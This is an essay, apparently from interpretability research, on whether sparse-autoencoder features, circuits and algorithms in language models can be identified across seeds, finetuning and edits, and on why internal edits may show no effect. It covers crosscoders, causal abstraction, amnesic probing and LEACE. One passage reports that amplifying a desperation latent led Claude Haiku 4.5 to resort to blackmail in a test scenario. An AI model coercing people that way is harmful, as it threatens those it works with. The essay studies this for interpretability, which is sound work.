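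Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that each feature has a counterpart. Even after rotation, the correlation between a latent's activity in one Pythia model and in another averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. In the bracket model, the SAE captured 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score in that model may mean only that two sets of activations are spread out in similar ways. McCann has not tested the result on models with ten billion parameters or more.

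McCann also found that, before any rotation, SAEs trained on different Pythia models had similar decoder directions at the middle layers, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling because directions in randomly rotated coordinates shouldn't match nearly so well. McCann concludes that decoder similarity alone is a misleading test. One possible explanation for the match is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved little during training. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting seed explains the matches an earlier study found between SAEs at different layers.

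### Four tests that can disagree

| Test | Two features count as the same if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | their directions are nearly parallel | Needs a shared set of coordinates |
| Same subspace | they belong to groups that span the same subspace | Can't separate the features within a group |
| Same triggers | they are active on the same inputs | Ignores what the model does with them |
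| Same effects | changing them alters later features and outputs alike | Effects can vary from prompt to prompt |

Two features can pass one of these tests and fail another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example from preliminary work at Anthropic that used a relative of the SAE. They asked a model what colour grass is. Two active latents seemed to be about green, since both were active on similar text about the colour and directly raised the scores of green-related words. Turning one down changed the answer to red, but turning the other down had no effect.

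The latent with no effect on the earlier answer mostly connected to later latents for web colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, turning this latent down changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Both latents were about green, but the model used them for different tasks.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections help in general. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked it to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. Seeing the connections improved its rankings modestly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 using only triggers and promoted words, and 0.355 when it could also see the connections.

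Goel and colleagues found several latents related to desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when they amplified it. The latents' connections suggested that this one was involved in acting on desperation and the others in discussing it. Similarly, a latent that is active on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might help a model quote or dispute the claim without affecting where the model itself thinks the tower is.

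Other work also distinguishes what activates a feature from what the feature does to the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents that mainly reflect the input are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant to the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect, depending on the input, so testing a feature's effect takes more than one prompt.

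Features can also keep their triggers while their directions change. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia models and matched latents by when they were active. Each model had about 50 long-lived latents whose triggers had largely settled within the first 1% of training, but whose decoder directions at that point were still almost unrelated to their final ones. Putting the early directions into the finished smaller model raised its prediction error about as much as removing the latents altogether. The later layers could not use the early directions in place of the final ones, even though the triggers were similar.

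Part of this change may occur because a latent's direction rotates along with everything around it. In one Pythia-70m model, McCann found that an SAE from one stage of training failed at another stage, but after a rotation it captured 73% of the variation there, compared with 91% at its own stage.

### An elephant feature before and after further training

Finetuning a model can make it unclear whether a feature is still the same feature. Suppose a latent is active wherever a text mentions an elephant, and after finetuning it is active only where the text also mentions Africa. If its direction and effects are unchanged, those two tests suggest that it is the old feature with an added condition. The test of triggers could give either answer, depending on how much change in the triggers a researcher allows.

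Stecher and colleagues match two latents only if their activity correlates at 0.5 or above. Suppose the elephant latent was active at 1,000 places in a very large sample, and is now active at only 400 of them, as strongly as before, and nowhere else. The correlation is about √(400/1,000) = 0.63, so it could still count as the same latent. If only 200 places remain, the correlation is about 0.45, and under their rule the old latent would count as gone and the current one as new.

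Several changes that each pass the 0.5 correlation threshold can also add up to one that fails it. If a latent keeps 40% of its triggers at each of three steps, it passes at every step, but the correlation between its first and last versions is only about 0.25. Nothing special happens in the model when the correlation crosses 0.5, so the choice between calling a latent "altered" and calling it "new" is partly a convention.

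Whether the latent still has the same content is a separate question. On an informational theory, a latent that used to indicate elephants and now indicates only African elephants has changed its content, even if its direction is the same. A functional-role theorist would also count the narrower range of inputs that activate the latent as a change, but would give weight to its unchanged effects.

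A model may have no single elephant feature to edit. In an online discussion, Newgas imagines a model that represents an elephant only as a combination of attributes, such as grey, big and mammal. Finetuning then teaches the model which animals are worth a lot of points in Scrabble. An older circuit for the fact that elephants are afraid of mice might keep responding to the old combination, while newer circuits respond to that combination plus a high Scrabble score. The model would then have two overlapping elephant patterns used by different circuits. Something similar could happen to a fact about the Eiffel Tower, so editing one pattern might leave some circuits working as before.

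Researchers often look for such changes with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activity level for a given text but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the direction for the original model shrinks to zero, that suggests, but does not prove, that finetuning introduced a new concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that standard crosscoders often wrongly identify features as existing in only one of two models. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat-finetuned version. A standard crosscoder listed 3,176 latents as existing only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it. In some cases, the training penalty had shrunk a weak direction in the base model to nothing. In others, the crosscoder had split one shared concept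 into separate latents for the two models, which made it look as if finetuning had deleted one feature and created another.

Training the crosscoder with a variant of TopK largely fixed both problems. One latent that this crosscoder still found only in the chat model was active when a user stated something false, so the method can find features related to what a model takes to be true.

Finetuning on a narrow topic can lead to the opposite mistake. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that such training changes few activations, so a standard crosscoder favours latents that the two models share and misses the new ones. Studies that implant a single false fact are probably more prone to this error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the crosscoder's objective, as well as the models themselves, affects which latents appear to belong to only one model.

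Even the improved crosscoder from Minder and colleagues can't resolve the elephant case because, as they acknowledge, it can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose triggers have shifted. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activity level for both models, so it can't represent one latent with different triggers in each.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) instead applies the original model's SAE, unchanged, to the finetuned model. Any difference in a latent's activity then comes from the model and not from retraining the SAE. This could show that the elephant latent no longer responds to some of the inputs that used to activate it. However, the original SAE may have no latent for a feature that finetuning created, and a rotation of the model's coordinates would look like a change in many features at once.

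### What a report of a changed belief feature can claim

A researcher who removes one latent found by one sparse autoencoder (SAE) can say that they changed the model's activations along one direction, and can report which texts activate the latent. To call the latent the model's feature for a particular claim, the researcher should also show that it reappears in SAEs trained from other seeds and that removing its counterparts has a similar effect. If the other SAEs recover the same subspace but not the same latent, the researcher should edit the whole subspace and say so in the report.

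Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 latents that lined up with a truth probe, but an SAE trained from another seed might have produced a different 16, with a larger or smaller effect on the model's answers. They also removed the probe's whole direction, and that result is easier to interpret in this respect because it doesn't depend on how an SAE divided up the activations.

Reporting what happened to a feature's triggers, direction and effects after a lasting edit is more informative than saying only that the feature "changed". For example, readers told that "the latent is now active on 40% of the texts that used to activate it, and still raises the same scores" can decide for themselves whether it is still the same feature.

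Calling something a belief feature also requires evidence that the model relies on it when drawing conclusions or acting as if the claim were true. A feature's triggers and label can't establish this, as the two green latents show. If the edit changes no outputs, evidence about the feature's role has to come from effects on later features and circuits, or from combining the edit with other interventions.

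## When two circuits count as the same computation

Two features can be about the same thing but take part in different computations, as the two latents for green do. To say what a feature does, a researcher has to say which computation it belongs to, and that requires a way to tell whether two computations are the same. Researchers also need to know whether an edit has changed the steps by which a model reaches an answer or only moved the same steps to other parts of the network.

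### Two ways to reach the same answer

Suppose part of a model works out whether exactly one of two Paris museums, the Louvre and the Orsay, is open. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. There are at least two ways to compute it:

- One or the other but not both: check whether at least one museum is open and whether both are, and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false.
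- The first without the second, or the second without the first: check whether only the Louvre is open and whether only the Orsay is, and answer yes if either is true.

The table shows the steps of both algorithms, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Louvre | Orsay | At least one | Both | Only the Louvre | Only the Orsay | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
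| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When exactly one museum is open, the "not both" algorithm's two checks give the same results whichever museum it is, while the "only" algorithm's checks give the same results when both museums are open as when neither is. No change of coordinates can turn one set of intermediate values into the other, because each set distinguishes cases that the other doesn't.

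Suppose an edit replaces the "not both" algorithm with the "only" algorithm, and the rest of the model uses just the final answer. A dispositionalist would say that no belief has changed. A functional-role theorist would also have to consider that the model has lost a state that stood for "at least one museum is open" and gained one that stands for "only the Louvre is open". But a state that feeds into a single answer plays very little of the role of a belief. Someone who believes that at least one museum is open will use that belief in deciding whether to travel into town, what to tell a friend and so on. If the model had used the lost state that widely, removing it would probably have changed some output, and the edit would not have been hidden.

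The model's view of whether exactly one museum is open is a harder case. It has the same causes and effects as before, but the steps between them are different. Functional-role theorists can reasonably disagree about whether a role includes those steps, and so about whether this one has changed. That question makes sense only if there is a fact about which algorithm the model was running.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

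The leading way to establish such a fact is causal abstraction. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and assigns each variable to some part of the network's activations. The researcher then makes matching changes to the network and the algorithm and checks that they have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

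τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable a separate group of units.

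The changes are usually interchange interventions. Suppose the "base" input is a day when only the Louvre is open, and the "source" input is a day when only the Orsay is open. In the "only" algorithm, copying the value of "only the Louvre" from the source changes it from 1 to 0. "Only the Orsay" is still 0, so the answer switches from yes to no. In the "not both" algorithm, the intermediate values are the same on both days, so copying them changes nothing. Networks that run the two algorithms therefore respond differently to interventions, even though their ordinary outputs always agree.

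Interchange-intervention accuracy scores a proposed match between a network and an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it for each variable as the share of all base-source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. Suppose a network computes XOR with one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and a researcher wrongly labels the "at least one" unit "only the Louvre". The outputs match for 10 of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 62.5%. With the right label, they match for all 16. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample.

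### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score would show which algorithm a network runs if only one algorithm and one location could achieve it. Méloux and colleagues tested that condition on a network they trained to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so it was small enough to search thoroughly.

They first tried every subset of units and connections as a network in its own right and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of labelling its units with logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the units' activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy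 of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer parts to spare for each task. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. Language models are enormous but also learn a huge number of tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

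The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. In another of the XOR networks, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings, but two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", used the same units and differed only in which activation counted as yes. These two could reasonably be called one algorithm. Other mappings put the same step in different units, which is a disagreement about location. Also, a "perfect circuit" in this study is just a part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, whether or not the whole network relies on it.

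XOR is also an easy test to pass because a candidate explanation can fail on only four inputs (apart from a little added noise), whereas a language task has many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

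### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there is good evidence that the circuit for a given behaviour isn't unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour on a task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The lower frequency in confident cases is mildly encouraging for work on well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

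Different circuits may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must produce "D". The same circuit-finding method was run three times on each of five Pythia models for each token group (common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures), giving 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and activations from one kind could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

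To check that their tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and answering from memory. The same tests correctly detected that the two rules used different computations. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component, so finer differences could exist in the copying task.

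Conversely, a single task may involve more than one computation. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which a model has to finish a sentence with the right name. If the sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John handed over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of four such tasks, including versions with three people or a different sentence structure. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and for some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's sentences.

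Circuits can also be less specific than their names suggest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did, because the circuits shared most of their parts. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within each task. A researcher who damages "the circuit for the tower's location" should check whether damaging an unrelated circuit has the same effect.

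Because naming a model's algorithm is so difficult, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without naming it. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter to the task. They then test whether a model's activations resemble its own variant's more closely than the other model's, allowing for linear changes of coordinates. The score is near 1 if the two models can't be distinguished this way and near 0 if they always can.

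One test of the method used hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

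Researchers could make the same comparison between a model and its edited copy. A low score would be evidence that the edit had changed the model's steps, even if nobody could describe those steps. The intermediate scores for the sorting algorithms also suggest that "the same computation" can be a matter of degree.

### A perfect match for any algorithm

In the XOR search, each variable had to correspond to particular units. Real networks spread information across many units, so researchers usually transform the activations first and then assign variables to parts of the result. The transformation has to be reversible, so that the researcher can change a variable and convert the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network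 perfectly under interchange interventions. The theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network already gives the right answers.

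Roughly, the match is possible because each input produces a different activation. A flexible enough transformation can map each activation to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires.

The museum algorithms on their own don't meet the second assumption, because their intermediate values no longer identify the input. But a transformer could keep the original information about both museums in the residual stream alongside those values. An unrestricted transformation could then match the model to either algorithm, both before and after the edit that replaced one with the other, so the edit would not count as a change of algorithm. We would learn nothing from causal abstraction that we couldn't learn by comparing outputs.

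Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such matches in practice. They trained nonlinear transformations to match Pythia models to a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, which checks the order of the two names. The accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The training rewards a transformation whenever the network gives the algorithm's answer after a swap, so a powerful transformation can learn to do much of the task itself.

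### Allowing only linear mappings

The simplest reply is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. Each layer begins by applying a matrix to its input from the residual stream, so the rest of the model can easily use linearly encoded information. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, nonlinear mappings gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear ones came close to that only after full training, and their match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

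In another example, from Geiger and colleagues, a small network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The researchers found no groups of individual units that fitted this algorithm, but they found a fit after rotating the coordinates used to describe the network's activations.

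Networks don't necessarily encode everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. On the task with two pairs of objects, information about the comparisons seemed hard to access by the third layer when the mappings were linear, but nonlinear mappings recovered it in every layer. Restricting mappings to linear ones also doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings even when they assigned variables to particular units, which is stricter than allowing any rotation.

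If only linear mappings are allowed, a researcher who edits a circuit could say that the model matched the "not both" algorithm before the edit and matches just the "only" algorithm after it. This claim is substantive, and others could check it. To conclude that the model has stopped representing "at least one museum is open", the researcher would also have to assume that the model doesn't represent it nonlinearly.

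### Asking for predictions about new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. If some set of interventions lets a researcher control a network as if it were running an algorithm, they are willing to say the network implements that algorithm. But they say that not every such claim explains something. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning.

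Two procedures for the task with two pairs illustrate this. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One procedure compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. The other compares only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The result for the first pair and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a change of variables turns one procedure into the other. On the minimal definition, each implements the other.

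The procedures lead to different predictions about a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair separately and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. We would have no reason to expect this if the child used the other procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that intuitions about which algorithm a system "really" uses come from expectations like these.

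The perfect matches with random networks seem to fail this test. Sutter and colleagues trained a transformation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. It did generalise to new sentences with the same names, so researchers have to test it on cases that differ in a relevant way. There is no general rule for choosing those cases, and Geiger and colleagues say that the right restrictions may vary with the system and the task.

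If an edit leaves a model's outputs the same for every input, new inputs can reveal a change in the algorithm only when combined with interventions or further training. Suppose developers train both versions of the museum model to report when both museums are open. The original version already has a state for "both", so it might learn this faster, at least if the edited version has no other easy way to get the information. If predictions like this succeeded, a researcher could say that the edit had changed the algorithm in a way that affects what the model would learn next. Those who count a model's response to training among its dispositions would then have a reason to treat the change as relevant to belief.

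### Certifying that a circuit is stable

The circuit a researcher finds may also depend on which examples they used. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running a circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random selection of examples. They certify a component as included if it is in the circuit in nearly every run, and as excluded if it is almost never there. They leave the remaining components undecided and drop them from the circuit.

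They proved, with 99.9% confidence, that a certified decision stays the same after up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

p is the probability of leaving out each example, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. The default settings for image models are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes. On three language tasks with GPT-2, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones and had 38% to 75% fewer connections.

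Anani and colleagues' theorem proves that their procedure gives the same result on similar datasets. This is narrower than their conclusion that the circuits provably reflect the concept in question rather than quirks of the dataset. A procedure that always picked the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be perfectly stable, even though 84 others exist. Certification could even hide redundancy, because if two components can do the same job and the choice between them varies from run to run, the procedure may leave both undecided and drop them.

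With certification, a researcher could say that the circuit this method finds in the edited model differs from the one it found before the edit, and that a slightly different set of examples wouldn't have removed the difference. But the model might still use the same algorithm, since two different stable circuits could carry it out.

### Accepting several explanations

The last reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Interpretability researchers could likewise keep several explanations of a network, as long as each helps them predict and control it.

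This standard needs safeguards, because it is easy to find patterns in a complicated system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends also running each interpretability method on a copy of the network with random weights. An explanation deserves attention only if it does clearly better on the trained network. A 100% match with a trained Pythia model would count for little if the same method also gave 100% on random weights.

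Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that researchers should claim only what their evidence can distinguish from the alternatives. If removing a circuit changes a model's answers on a set of prompts, that shows the effect of the removal on those prompts, but not that the circuit is the only one responsible. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Likewise, the two museum algorithms always give the same outputs, so only an intervention on the intermediate steps can tell them apart.

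Someone who takes this pragmatic view can report that swapping a certain activation left the answer unchanged before the edit and reverses it afterward, and that the "only" algorithm predicts this better than the "not both" algorithm. This would satisfy an interpretationist, who also attributes beliefs according to what predicts well. A representationalist, however, wants to know which states the model actually had. If several incompatible explanations predict every intervention equally well, the representationalist must find another reason to prefer one, or accept that there may be no fact about which intermediate states the edit changed.

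## Why an internal edit can have no visible effect

If an edit inside a model doesn't change its answers, the simplest explanation is that the model never used what the edit removed. At least three other explanations are possible, and they differ in what they imply about belief. To tell them apart, we need an account of what it means for a model to use information.

### Harding's three conditions

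Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could get the property wrong.

A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information. Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher could check this by changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

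Beliefs can be false, so an account of belief must allow for error. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because this makes claims about a model less general. A task-relative definition is still useful here, because a model might use the Eiffel Tower's location to answer questions but not to give directions, and researchers see an edit's effects only on the tasks they test.

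Researchers usually test whether a model uses information about a property by editing its internal representations. In Harding's version of the test, the edit must make the property harder to read for every plausible probe, while leaving the results of probes for other properties about the same. If the model's performance then gets worse in the way we would expect from losing that property, the model was using the information. For example, a model might complete "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, the edit probably damaged something else.

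No experiment can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so real experiments only approximate this test. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. If the model reads the information in a way that none of those probes does, the edit may leave the information usable, and the model's answers may stay the same for that reason alone.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

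When an edit has no visible effect, there are four main possibilities:

- The model never used the information.
- The model had another copy of the information, or another route to the answer, and that was enough.
- Later components compensated by doing something they don't normally do.
- The edit changes the model's behaviour, but only on inputs that nobody tested.

A small example shows how these differ. Suppose a model has two internal states, a and b, which are both 1 when the text is about something in Paris and both 0 when it is about something in Rome. The model's output is the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", so a positive number means that it answers "Paris". Here are four ways the model could compute that lead:

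| Model | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Unused | 6b − 2 |
| Two copies | 3a + 3b − 2 |
| Backup | 6a + 6r − 2, where r is b − a if that is positive, and 0 otherwise |
| Untested input | 6b − 2 on the test questions, 6a − 2 on requests for directions |

For a text about the Eiffel Tower, every version gives a lead of 4. The next table shows the lead after various edits. "Erasing" a state means setting it to 0. The edits in the last column also keep every other internal number at its normal value.

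| Model | Erase a | Erase b | Erase both | Erase a, hold the rest fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Backup | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Untested input: test questions | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Untested input: directions | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Erasing a never changes the answer to a test question. In the model with two copies, it does shrink the correct answer's lead from 4 to 1. A researcher who recorded scores as well as answers would notice this, unless a later step capped the lead at 1. Erasing b as well reveals the redundancy, because the model answers correctly with either state but not when both are erased. In the model that doesn't use a, erasing a makes no difference even when b is missing.

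The backup model normally relies entirely on a. Erasing a raises r from 0 to 1, which restores the lead. Erasing a while holding r at 0 prevents this, and the answer changes to "Rome". The unused and untested-input models give identical results on every test question, whatever the researcher erases, so the researcher can tell them apart only by using new questions.

In a language model, the researcher first has to find b and r. Some evidence suggests that real models have such backups. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and others in which normally inactive components took over after researchers removed an earlier one. Harding suggests applying the readout to each later layer in turn. If the lead drops just after the edit and recovers a few layers later, something has probably compensated for the edit. If it never drops, the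 model may not use the edited state, or another copy may already have been enough.

Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth probe's whole direction at one layer and found that about four in five answers stayed the same. The model may not have used that direction for those answers, or it may have had the same information elsewhere as well. Editing that direction alone can't show which explanation is correct.

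### Erasing a property with amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the best-known test of whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in the activations of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then used the altered activations to predict words.

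Removing so many directions could damage the model regardless of what information they carried, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, which is high because the model could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
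| Grammatical relations between words | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Where phrases start | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Where phrases end | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing. But erasing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at all. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property was erased.

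Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries to predict words at that point in the network, but they suggest that it may have processed them in earlier layers. If so, phrase boundaries would be unused only in the later layers, and the same edit could have had an effect in an earlier one.

The result also depended on the input. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, while random removal left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. The effects are small, but they suggest that finding no effect on one kind of input is weak evidence about another.

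The large effects in the table are also hard to interpret, because removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional activation leaves very little of it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the damage can't be attributed to the missing information. For example, accuracy was 9% after erasing grammatical relations and 5% after removing random directions.

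They got much clearer results with more precise methods, including LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure". *LEACE* (2023) contains a proof that a linear probe can do no better than ignoring the activation if and only if every class has the same average activation. (This applies to probes trained with the usual kinds of error measure.) The method makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It replaces an activation x with

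x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

| Property | Accuracy after LEACE | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 87% | 94% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 71% | 94% |
| Broad parts of speech | 90% | 94% |

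Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then supplied the correct labels again and retrained the prediction step, which brought accuracy to about 97% for all three properties. This supports the view that BERT uses the information, but the model seems to depend on grammatical relations far less than the original fall from 94% to 7% suggested.

A model may have used a property even if precisely erasing it has no effect. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes can't detect the property. Suppose a number in the activation is −1 for half of true statements, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all false statements. The average is 0 for both true and false statements, so the guarantee holds, but a later step that ignored the minus sign could separate them perfectly. Copies of the property could also survive in other layers or at other positions in the text. The LEACE paper introduces a procedure that erases the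 property at every layer in turn, which removes many of these copies, but not ones that a linear probe can't detect.

### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

An edit that does change the answer can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where John gives something to Mary, for example, the model has to supply Mary's name. It prefers the correct name by about 3.5 points on average. They looked for a direction in one feedforward layer that carried the order of the two names. They trained the direction so that copying the activation's value along it from a sentence with the names reversed would make the model favour the wrong name.

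Copying along this direction cut the lead by 46.7%. But copying the layer's whole activation, which includes this direction, increased the lead slightly, by 8%.

In their explanation, the trained direction combined two unrelated parts. The "causally disconnected" part varied with the order of the names, but the layer's output matrix discarded it. The "dormant" part could affect the output but hardly varied between sentences. Copying along the combined direction used the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to an unusual value.

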